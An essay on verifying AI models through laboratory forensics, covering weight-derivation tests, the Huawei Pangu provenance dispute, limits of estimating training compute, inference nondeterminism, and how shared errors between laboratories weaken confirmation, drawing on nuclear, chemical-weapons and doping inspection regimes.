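When two laboratories test the same sample, the examiner also needs a rule for combining their results. Suppose each laboratory reports a substance in 1 percent of samples that don't contain it and misses it in 10 percent of samples that do, and their errors are independent. If the examiner requires both to find the substance, the chance of a false positive falls to 0.01 percent, but the chance of a miss rises to 19 percent. If one positive is enough, the chance of a false positive is about 2 percent and the chance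 of a miss is 1 percent. WADA's treatment of the B sample resembles the strict rule, and the OPCW's conclusion about the disputed soil resembles the lenient one. The strict rule makes more sense when a finding leads directly to punishment, and the lenient one when a finding only prompts further inquiry.

For a measured quantity, the examiner must check whether two results differ by more than their uncertainties can explain. A legal limit also needs a safety margin. Athletes may have up to 1,000 nanograms of the asthma drug salbutamol per millilitre of urine, but laboratories report a violation only above 1,200. If the measurement has a standard uncertainty of 100 nanograms per millilitre, an athlete exactly at the limit would test above 1,200 by chance about once in 44 tests.

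An AI laboratory could face either kind of question. Whether someone trained one model from another's weights is a yes-or-no question, for which blanks and a heavy penalty for false positives would be useful. Whether a training run exceeded a compute limit is a question of quantity. Suppose the limit were 10²⁵ operations and the standard uncertainty of an estimate were a factor of three. To wrongly accuse a developer exactly at the limit no more than once in 20 cases, the examiner would have to act only on estimates above

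3^1.645 × 10²⁵ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵

A developer that used six times the permitted compute would then escape detection about half the time. The laboratory would need a more precise method to solve this, not a harsher penalty for false positives.

The table compares the four systems' main rules.

| System | Who chooses the laboratory | What the laboratory sees | When results disagree | Rights of the accused |
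|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | IAEA staff | A code number | New measurement or samples; no published tie-break rule | State can explain its activities |
| OPCW | Director-General | Unmarked containers | OPCW weighs the results; in Ukraine it published both | Inspected state can keep part of the sample |
| Test-ban treaty | Technical staff, from certified laboratories | A filter from a publicly known station | States judge the data | State can explain; can keep portions during an inspection |
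| WADA | Body that ordered the test | Number, sport and sex | Finding falls if B does not confirm A | Second analysis, records and appeal |

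## What can a laboratory learn from a finished model's weights today?

A laboratory with a model's weights can tell fairly reliably whether the model was built from another one. It can't yet tell with any known accuracy how much computing the training took, what data the developer used, or whether the model was trained on another model's answers.

A laboratory can read the number of weights, the number of layers and the vocabulary size directly from the file. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their weights for each token, and the settings file that comes with the weights shows how large that part is. By the six-operations rule, training a model that uses 8 billion weights takes about 48 billion operations per token, but the laboratory still has to estimate the number of tokens.

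### How a derivation test works

A developer can start a new model from random weights or from the weights of an existing model, which usually takes far less compute. Further training of an existing model is called fine-tuning if it is short and continued pretraining if it is long. In a derivation test, a laboratory compares a suspect model with a model it may have been built from to find out whether the two share a starting point.

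The most rigorous version is in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Its null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to disprove, is that the two models began from independently chosen random weights. Two models trained on exactly the same text therefore still count as independent if their starting weights were chosen independently.

Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes a number using its own weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, because a model with renumbered units and matching connections computes exactly the same thing. In two independently trained models, unit 17 of one is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 17 of the other than unit 4,302. If someone trained one model starting from the other's weights, the two units numbered 17 usually still resemble each other, because training adjusts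 units gradually and doesn't reorder them.

To turn this into a test, the examiner first calculates how similar the two sets of weights are, position by position. The examiner then renumbers one model's units at random, calculates the similarity again, and repeats this 99 times. If b of the renumbered copies score at least as high as the original, then, ignoring ties,

p = (b + 1) / (99 + 1)

For independent models, the original numbering is effectively another random numbering, so its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to hundredth. A p-value of 0.01 therefore occurs in 1 percent of independent pairs. This holds whatever data the developers used, and the examiner needn't train any models to establish it. It requires only that training treated all the units in a layer alike, as the usual methods do.

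With 99 renumberings the p-value can't fall below 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit of one model with the most similar unit of the other, one to one, and checks whether partners have the same number. It measures this with Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's number and its partner's. If a layer had five units and only the third and fourth had swapped partners, Σd² would be 2 and r would be 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five units can fall into order by luck, but for ten units the chance that independent models pair up in perfect order is 1 in 3.6 million. A layer of Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, has 11,008 units. For related models, Zhu and colleagues combined all 32 layers and got p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for their software to represent.

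They tested 21 published models with this architecture. Public records show that 69 of the 210 possible pairs are related, and the tests identified all 69. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was first trained on. The method also linked Miqu, a larger model leaked from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

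Zhu and colleagues also checked whether similar training could cause a false alarm. They trained two models with the same architecture on the same text, but with different starting weights and a different order of documents. Four tests at each of four stages of training gave 16 p-values between 0.027 and 0.93. One was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce. These models were trained on only 18 billion tokens, while commercial models are trained on trillions.

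A laboratory that compared a suspect model with 1,000 published models at a threshold of 0.01 should expect about ten false matches. It could avoid nearly all of them with a threshold of one in a billion, which would still have caught every related pair among the 21 models.

Zhu and colleagues have a second test for models with different architectures. Its p-values are not exact, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values should be. They used the test to identify which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in two smaller models.

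### What a tiny p-value does not cover

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, get p-values from a single pair of matrices. Every language model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Their method finds the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's. If the models are unrelated, this rotation should be random. If they are related, it should mostly match each column of one table with a single column of the other. A number called the trace, c, measures how well the columns match, and for a table with n columns the p-value is at most about

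n! × exp(−c²/2)

The factor n! is a penalty for having picked the best of all possible column orders. With 1,000 columns, a trace below about 109 is no evidence that the models are related. Related models typically have a trace of around 0.4 × n, or 400 here, which gives a p-value of roughly 10⁻³²⁰⁰⁰. The guarantee is weaker than in the test by Zhu and colleagues, because the proof that the rotation is random applies to a freshly initialised table, not a trained one.

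A p-value of 10⁻³²⁰⁰⁰ rules out coincidence, but it doesn't account for laboratory mistakes. If staff mix up two files once in 10,000 cases, the laboratory's error rate will be about 1 in 10,000, however small its p-values are.

A match also doesn't prove that anyone copied a trained model. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models using two sets of text and two random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting weights. Their method matched the models that shared a seed, even when the text differed, and found no significant match between models that shared only the text. Two companies could in principle start from the same weights by accident if they used the same architecture, software and default seed. That is unlikely for large commercial models, but a laboratory should rule it out before it reports copying.

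A match also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't reconstruct a family tree. Some later work tries to distinguish degrees of relationship. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) separates models with independent origins, models of different sizes from the same series, and models that share a parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests claims of direct descent. It reports an AUC of 0.977 for the Llama 3 family, which means a true claim scores higher than a false one about 98 percent of the time. An earlier method it tested tended strongly to call unrelated models related.

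### Error rates on published models

Several recent methods for telling whether two models are related make no errors on their own test sets. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The method uses the two models' vocabulary tables to line up their internal coordinates, then compares their attention matrices, the weights that control which earlier tokens a model draws on. The whole comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. On a scale up to 100, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored above 96, and no unrelated pair scored above 1.5.

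The gap is narrower for models that changed more. Meta made a 1-billion-weight Llama model by pruning (removing parts of) a larger model. That pair's score, calculated from the published statistics, is only about 4. Zhang and Goldstein got a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ for the same kind of pair, so a laboratory could resolve a weak result from one method by trying another.

Finding no false positives in 90 pairs of unrelated models is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 3 percent. The pairs also come from just 20 models, each used nine times, so they contain less information than 90 pairs that shared no models would. A laboratory whose findings could lead to sanctions would need a much larger test.

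Many evaluations are also too easy. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeedPrints* that earlier work mostly tested models after fine-tuning, when a model's parent is much easier to detect. They warn that this may create a false sense of safety. Owners can also alter weights in ways that weaken the evidence.

The benchmark in *modelDNA* (2026) has 13 related pairs of models and 107 unrelated pairs. It takes each model's parentage from its publisher's documents, so even the answers it counts as correct can be uncertain. Relying on those documents is reasonable for well-known models, but an AI laboratory would exist largely to check them, so it would need test models whose history someone had observed. The benchmark also includes a compressed copy and a model with duplicated layers, for which the correct response is to abstain. An inspectorate should also let laboratories abstain,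 because a laboratory that must answer yes or no will sometimes guess.

### Testing a model from its answers

When an owner offers a model only as an online service, a laboratory must work from its outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the suspect model and the candidate parent and count how often both produce the same next token. They choose prompts without an obvious continuation, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way.

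No fixed level of agreement proves descent, so they also measure how often the suspect agrees with several unrelated control models. They report a match only if the suspect agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with every control. Suppose the suspect matched the candidate on 60 percent of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 45 percent. The 15-point difference is nearly seven times its standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

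The controls are essential because raw similarity can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that the original Llama's text predictions are closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's are, even though Meta made Code Llama from Llama 2 and trained the original Llama independently.

Nikolić and colleagues report results on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Between 90 and 95 percent of the matches the test reported were real (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real matches (its recall). *Witness Overlap* (2026), by a different team, describes a rerun of the test on 176 models. The rerun found 146 of 160 derived pairs, or 91 percent, and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

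The importance of a false-match rate of one in 2,400 depends on how many pairs a laboratory screens. If it screened 10,000 pairs and only one was related, it should expect about four false matches and have a 90% chance of finding the real one, so most of its reported matches would be wrong. A test with this error rate is useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, and the laboratory could then ask for their weights.

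*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of possible parents for a suspect model rather than a single one. The method removes candidates until those left no longer differ significantly in how close they are to the suspect. This suits cases where several possible parents are related to each other.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

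In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused the Chinese company Huawei of having built its Pangu Pro model from Qwen2.5-14B, published by Alibaba. Huawei had presented Pangu Pro as its own work. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer copies parts of an existing model several times to make a larger mixture-of-experts model and then trains it further.

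Their statistic is simply the standard deviation of the numbers in each attention matrix, a measure of how widely they spread. Each layer has four of these matrices and Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so the model becomes four curves of 48 points. They rescaled the curves to remove differences in overall size, then correlated each Pangu curve with the matching Qwen curve. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

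Some evidence supported the claim. Several models with a documented parent had almost the same curves as that parent, including one that Alibaba had made by upcycling. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar curves in their feed-forward layers, a different part of the model.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation within days. It said that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences for the open-source code it used.

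A correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence of shared ancestry than it looks. Two unrelated children's heights, measured on every birthday, correlate almost perfectly because both children grow. Similarly, if the spread of the weights tends to rise or fall with depth in many models, their curves will correlate without shared ancestry. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attributed to shared infrastructure and methods. They calculated p-values for their correlations, but the standard calculation treats neighbouring layers as independent, and points on a smooth curve are not. The renumbering test avoids this problem because it generates its own set of chance results for comparison.

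Other researchers later tested whether the statistic separates related from unrelated models, with mixed results. In Zhang and Goldstein's test, it correctly classified 99.6 percent of cases on LeaFBench, a benchmark that *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes as 149 model instances built on seven base models. Zeng and colleagues tested it on more heavily changed models, with ten related pairs for each of six kinds of change. They set the threshold so that at most 1 percent of the 90 unrelated pairs would match, which meant none. The statistic then identified all the related pairs after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or the addition of images and sound, but only eight of ten after upcycling, four of ten after pruning and three of ten after continued pretraining. Overall, it identified 75 percent of the related pairs, and its AUC was 0.957.

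The second test is closer to the Pangu case, because the accusation was that Huawei had upcycled Qwen and then trained it on about 13 trillion more tokens. Zeng and colleagues' figures also show that the statistic can provide only weak evidence that one model was derived from another. Even fine-tuned models nearly identical to their parents scored only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair, because a correlation can't exceed 1 and unrelated pairs' scores varied widely. Zeng and colleagues' own measure put the same models 354 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair.

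The statistic was therefore a reason to investigate Pangu, but it could not support the charges of plagiarism and "information fabrication" that Yoon and colleagues published with it. Their description of the model also needed checking, because it gives the claimed training as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. The later tests do not clear Huawei either, and a February 2026 version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper still lists Pangu Pro under "models of unclear origin".

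When the accusation appeared, nobody had agreed on a threshold, a set of unrelated pairs for comparison or a second method to confirm a match. The statistic's standing in the literature is still unclear. A survey, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), lists it beside the methods of Zeng and colleagues and of Zhang and Goldstein, and describes the pattern it measures as difficult to remove even by continued training. Yet the statistic found only three pairs in ten after continued training.

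### Training compute

No validated method seems to exist for estimating training compute from weights alone. But testing whether one model was derived from another can still expose a false declaration, for example when a company says it lightly retrained an existing model and the two turn out to be unrelated.

A match settles less. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training a model with about 7 billion weights on another 5.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that took

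6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10¹² ≈ 2.3 × 10²³ operations

A derivation test would correctly link the model to its parent, but an examiner who assumed that a derived model took little compute to train would overlook a large training run.

The results of Zeng and colleagues suggest that the distance between a parent model and its child doesn't grow steadily with further training, so an examiner may not be able to use it to date a model the way a nuclear laboratory dates plutonium by its americium. The table gives their similarity score for six models after continued pretraining, in standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs.

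| Parent | Purpose of extra training | Extra tokens | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Code | 500 billion | 269 |
| Gemma 2B | Code | 500 billion | 198 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mathematics | 700 billion | 250 |
| Qwen2 7B | Mathematics | 700 billion | 183 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 1 trillion | 178 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 5.5 trillion | 135 |

Of the two models made from Qwen2.5 7B, the one trained on 5.5 times as many tokens scored 43 points lower. The two models made from Gemma, a Google series, were trained on the same number of tokens, but their scores differ by 71 points. Americium builds up at a fixed rate, but how far weights move depends on the size of the model, the data and the developer's settings. Someone might calibrate such a clock for a single model series with known settings, but it would be of little use against a developer who keeps the settings secret.

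A laboratory can also run the model and measure its loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that relates the loss L to the number of weights N and training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The formula gives a loss of about 1.95 for 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens. An examiner who knew the number of weights (N) and measured the loss (L) could solve for the number of tokens (D). But a 1 percent error in the measured loss, in either direction, could put the answer anywhere from about 7 to 39 trillion tokens. The formula also describes one team's data and methods. A developer with better methods reaches the same loss with fewer tokens, so the examiner would overestimate that developer's compute.

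Outside estimates of compute do seem to err in that direction. Anthropic writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of its models' training compute have typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It had corrected such a figure before, telling a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so these estimates were made without them and are a check on outside estimates in general, not on weight forensics. They do show that estimators can share a bias, which averaging more estimates won't remove.

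Even an accurate total for training compute could hide a small amount of training that matters a lot. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1, which taught the model to work through problems step by step, probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. That training greatly improved the model's abilities. A laboratory whose estimates could be off by a factor of two would not notice a 10 percent addition.

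Records are better evidence of compute than weights are. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one advantage of compute limits is that outside parties, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can verify how much compute a developer used. A laboratory could then check whether the model it received is consistent with those records.

### Training data

A laboratory can learn almost nothing about a model's training data from derivation tests, because their designers made them insensitive to it. Zhang and Goldstein noticed that small models trained on the same text developed similar block patterns in their attention layers, but they did not turn this into a test.

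An examiner can learn more by asking a model about rare material. In 2024 the developers of MiniCPM, a Chinese model, suspected that an American student project called Llama3-V had copied it. Investigators asked the suspect model to read oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing that few models have learned. Zhang and Goldstein recount that this test provided useful evidence. But a shared unusual skill shows only that knowledge passed from one model to the other or that both had the same source, not that anyone copied weights. The examiner also has to know in advance which rare material to ask about.

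A more rigorous test needs the developer's help. Developers shuffle their training text, and a model tends to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of one model's training documents to test whether a suspect model predicts the later ones better. An unrelated model's predictions are independent of that random order, so the p-value is exact. A developer unwilling to reveal all its data could disclose the order of only some documents, such as the Wikipedia articles.

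A laboratory might use the same idea to check a declaration. If a developer deposited its document order before training, a strong correlation would support its account of those documents, but would not reveal any documents it left out. The tests also require either generating a large amount of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability without any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore count a distilled student as independent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven methods, does the same. Nine of its 46 unrelated pairs are a teacher and its distilled student. By this standard, a match between student and teacher is a false positive.

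That standard is right for detecting copied weights, but it leaves a gap for an inspectorate concerned with compute. A distilled student model may take little compute to train because someone else has already trained the teacher. If the teacher came from an undeclared training run, testing the student's weights against every published model would show no derivation, and the examiner would see only a fairly small and unusually capable model.

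The word "distillation" can also confuse an examiner. The Chinese company DeepSeek published several models that it called distillations of its R1 model, but it made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. A derivation test would link them to Qwen or Llama, not to R1. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its fingerprint survives "distillation-related modifications", which may well mean cases of this kind, in which the student started from its original parent's weights.

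Similar answers from two models are weak evidence that one was distilled from the other, because models with different origins often give nearly identical replies to open-ended questions. There seems to be no validated way to tell from a model's weights which model it was distilled from. To show that a developer had trained on answers from another company's model, an investigator would probably need the training data or the records of the service that supplied the answers.

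## Why is repeating a weight analysis different from repeating an isotope measurement?

Two laboratories that examine the same AI model can start from identical evidence, which nuclear laboratories almost never can. If they also run the same program, they should get nearly the same result. This makes careless or dishonest work easier to catch, but it also makes agreement less informative, because a flawed method will give both laboratories the same wrong answer.

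### Exact copies

A nuclear sample holds a limited amount of material, and measuring it often destroys it. Venchiarutti and colleagues report that the laboratory at Geel heated its reference particles until the instrument had consumed them all. Geel sent ten samples to the laboratory at Seibersdorf, which used up two of them to check for contamination and plan the measurement. About one picogram of natural uranium still got in from the surroundings, and a whole particle held only about 3.6 picograms. Seibersdorf had hoped to check the particles' isotope ratios at the same time, but couldn't because it did not know how much stray uranium each sample contained.

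Model files don't have these problems. Copying a file doesn't use it up, so a hundred laboratories can each receive all of it, and nothing one laboratory does to its copy affects the others. The copies are also identical, whereas one swipe may carry the important grains and the next may not.

Laboratories can confirm that their copies are identical by comparing hashes. A hash is a short number that a program calculates from the whole file. One common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit changes about half the bits of the hash. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so two different files will practically never share one by accident, and nobody knows how to construct two that do.

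A model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, fills about 140 gigabytes. The examiner would calculate the file's hash before sending out copies, and each laboratory would calculate it again on arrival. If the two 64-character hashes match, all 1.1 trillion bits of the copy match the original. The examiner can also store the file and reanalyse it any number of times, even decades later with better methods. Sports authorities reanalyse stored urine in the same way, but each test uses up some of the sample.

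A hash can't show that the examiner has the right file. If a developer hands over a small, harmless model instead of the one it uses, every laboratory will receive the same wrong model and their results will agree. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, chooses where to take a swipe sample. The hash also changes if someone converts the file to another format, even if every weight stays the same, so the examiner has to settle the format first. Anyone can look up the hash of a published model, which makes it harder to hide the model's identity from a laboratory.

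### Why the same model can give different answers

Running the same program on the same file doesn't always give exactly the same result. Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, so they round the result of each calculation. The order in which a chip adds numbers can therefore change the total.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The example uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which developers often run models. The next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds 0.0016, the result rounds back down to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027. In a 32-bit format, both orders give about 1.0043.

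To run a model, a chip adds up billions of products, and different types of chip divide the work differently. Servers also process several users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that changing the batch size can change the order of the additions. The same request can then get a different answer depending on how many others are in its batch, even when the software makes no random choices.

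This hardly matters for a derivation test that compares weights directly. Rounding might occasionally change which of two almost equally similar units is the closer match, but it can't plausibly make thousands of unrelated units line up in order.

Rounding matters much more when a laboratory has to judge a model by the text it produces. Even if the software always picks the most probable next token, a tiny error can decide between two tokens that are almost tied, and all the text after that point may differ. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On another set-up, "have" was slightly ahead, with 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent for "know", so the two answers diverged.

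Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. In bfloat16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, neither varied on this test. The competition had only 30 problems, so a few changed answers moved the score a lot. On a test with 500 problems, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was about 1 point.

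More recent measurements show that these differences are common and that nearly all of them can be removed. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on four tests, using three types of NVIDIA chip. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the text differed between at least two of the chip types on 31 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and the test.

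One remedy, which Yuan and colleagues developed, is to store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32. In the tests by Cooper and colleagues, this reduced the share of problems with different text to at most 0.51 percent. It doesn't guarantee identical results, because the chips still add in different orders and some tokens are very nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues found that ten times more precision gives only about ten times fewer changed tokens. Long answers are therefore still at risk. If rounding changes one token in 100,000, the chance that it changes at least one token in an answer of 10,000 tokens is

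1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 percent

Cooper and colleagues therefore fixed the order of the additions in the model's linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic, so that every chip carries out the same steps. They used hashes to check that all three chips produced identical bits in these layers. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the chips then produced the same text for every problem. In the twelfth, the text differed for one problem because of a rounding difference in the attention layers, where they had not fixed the order.

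Laboratories would also have to agree on details as minor as the date in the prompt. The standard prompt for one of the Llama models includes the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, Cooper and colleagues found that the new date alone could change the text on up to 37.6 percent of problems. Two laboratories that ran the same test on different days might wrongly attribute such differences to their chips or to each other's work.

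An international network would probably also have to deal with chips from different manufacturers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures this kind of variation on Huawei's Ascend 910 as well as on three NVIDIA chips. Cooper and colleagues call identical results across manufacturers an open problem. They describe a program called Hawkeye that imitates the rounding of NVIDIA chips on ordinary processors, though much more slowly, and a laboratory without NVIDIA chips might use it. For most purposes, laboratories would only need to agree in advance on how far two results may differ.

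### What a matching result proves

Cooper and colleagues' method makes results repeatable because all the chips make the same errors, but it doesn't make the results more accurate. When the team compared it with a more precise 64-bit calculation, its errors were about as large as those of the earlier 32-bit method.

If two laboratories run the same forensic program on the same file and get the same score, this shows that neither of them altered the result or mixed up the files. False reports are also easier to detect than in swipe analysis, where a laboratory that hides a finding of enriched uranium can blame the discrepancy on uneven dust. If an AI laboratory reports "no relation" when the agreed program finds a strong match, anyone with the file and the program can rerun the analysis, and a single rerun may be enough to expose the false report.

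Repeating a weight analysis can't show that the laboratories have interpreted the score correctly. In the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, anyone who repeats the published calculation should get the same average correlation with Alibaba's model, 0.927. The disagreement is over whether such a correlation shows that Huawei copied the weights.

A dishonest laboratory might therefore argue for a method that favours its government instead of falsifying the result. If several methods are defensible, this would be harder to expose than a false number. The network could make it harder to do by having laboratories commit to a method before they see the file.

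### When laboratories make the same mistake

Suppose two laboratories each reach the wrong conclusion in a share p of cases, and let r be the correlation between their errors. If their errors are independent, r is 0. If they always make the same errors, r is 1. The chance that both are wrong about the same case is

P = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The p² term is the chance that two independent laboratories would both be wrong, and the rest comes from weaknesses they share. If each laboratory is wrong in 5 percent of cases and r is 0.5, P is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6 percent. This is more than ten times the 0.25 percent expected if the laboratories were independent.

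This difference greatly affects how much a second laboratory's agreement adds to the evidence. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models a network screens break a rule, and that each laboratory misses 5 percent of those models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If one laboratory flags a model, there is a 50 percent chance that the model broke the rule. The table shows the chance when a second laboratory also flags it.

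| Correlation between errors | Chance both are wrong | Innocent models both accuse, of 950 | Chance that a model both accuse is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | about 2 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | about 25 | 65% |
| 1 (same method) | 5% | about 48 | 50% |

If both laboratories use the same method, the second accusation adds no evidence. Adding more laboratories may not help much either. Suppose the correlation between laboratories' errors is 0.5 because about 2.6 percent of models have some feature that misleads every laboratory. Ten laboratories would all be wrong about those models, so going from two laboratories to ten would lower the rate of unanimous errors only from 2.63 to 2.56 percent.

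If an American and a Chinese laboratory run the same program, they will make the same honest mistakes, even though they have different reasons to lie. For their errors to be independent, they need different methods, code and assumptions. One could use the renumbering test of Zhu and colleagues, which compares the order of hidden units, and the other could use Zhang and Goldstein's test, which compares the models' vocabulary tables. The tests use different parts of the file, so a quirk in one part would be less likely to mislead both laboratories. However, neither test could distinguish copying from two models accidentally starting with the same random weights.

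Writing separate code for the same method helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification and ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of those cases, far more than if their errors had been independent. Several programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

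Nuclear laboratories have an advantage because they can measure the same ratio with different kinds of instrument. According to Jakopič and colleagues, the participants in NUSIMEP-8 used four techniques for uranium. Ten used a mass spectrometer with a hot plasma, six used one that evaporates the sample from a heated filament, and one used a particle accelerator. The other two measured the alpha particles that uranium gives off as it decays, which doesn't involve sorting atoms by mass. A fault in the plasma would affect ten results but not the other nine. AI laboratories can vary their software, but there is no second kind of instrument for examining the weights.

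Nobody yet knows how strongly AI forensic laboratories' errors would correlate. In the OPCW's tests, seven of 14 designated laboratories missed the same chemical, so even experienced laboratories can make the same mistake. To measure the correlation, an AI network would have to give its laboratories many models whose history it already knew.

### A ratio and an inference

An isotope ratio has one accepted definition, and a sample has one true ratio, whichever technique a laboratory uses to measure it. The organisers of NUSIMEP-8 could therefore score every laboratory's uranium-235/238 result against a single reference value.

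Inferring enrichment from the isotope ratio is also straightforward, because the physics that links them does not depend on how people run their plants. A grain that was clearly enriched in 1996 would still be clearly enriched today.

The conclusion that a developer used undeclared compute depends on several steps. A laboratory has to estimate the compute, which requires assumptions about the developer's methods and data, and someone then has to compare the estimate with what the developer was obliged to report.

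The IAEA also has to draw inferences, as it did about the depleted uranium in the Australian building, but its laboratories only have to measure the isotope ratio. An AI laboratory could likewise report only a similarity score and its p-value, and leave the conclusion to an inspectorate. It has no comparable number to report for compute, because its estimate already depends on most of the disputed assumptions.

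Those assumptions also go out of date. If developers find a way to get the same performance with a third of the compute, every laboratory that calibrated its estimates on older models will overestimate the compute used by a factor of three, and their close agreement will make the wrong figure look reliable. To prevent this, someone would have to keep training new models with recorded amounts of compute, using developers' current methods. Developers might not reveal those methods, and a developer could change its methods to mislead the laboratories.

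### Same data, different analysts

Experts can reach different conclusions from identical data, even when they have no reason to lie. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of professional football matches, covering about 2,000 players and 3,100 referees. Each team was asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

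Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and nine did not. If an organiser had hired two of the 29 teams at random, the chance of getting one verdict of each kind would have been

2 × (20/29) × (9/28) ≈ 44 percent

The teams expressed the effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The estimates differed partly because the teams used different statistical models and adjusted for different things, such as a player's position. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation.

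The verdicts make the teams look more divided than they were. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, and many teams that reached different verdicts had fairly similar estimates on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in brain imaging. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, they gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular parts of the brain. No two teams analysed the scans in exactly the same way.

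On one question, 84 percent of the teams answered yes, on three others about 6 percent did, and on the remaining five between 21 and 37 percent did. On the most divided question, two randomly chosen teams would have disagreed 47 percent of the time. Some teams gave different answers even though their maps of brain activity, an intermediate step in the analysis, were very similar. As in the football study, much of the disagreement arose when the teams turned their results into a yes or no.

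These studies probably overstate how much the laboratories in a well-run network would disagree, because the teams were free to choose their methods. A network could prescribe the program, the comparison models and the threshold. The laboratories would then disagree less often, but the correlation between their errors would rise towards 1, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that the result was correct. A network could keep some of the consistency and some of the independence by having one laboratory follow the prescribed method while another chose its own without seeing the first result. It should also ask both for their scores, because nearly identical scores may lead to opposite verdicts.

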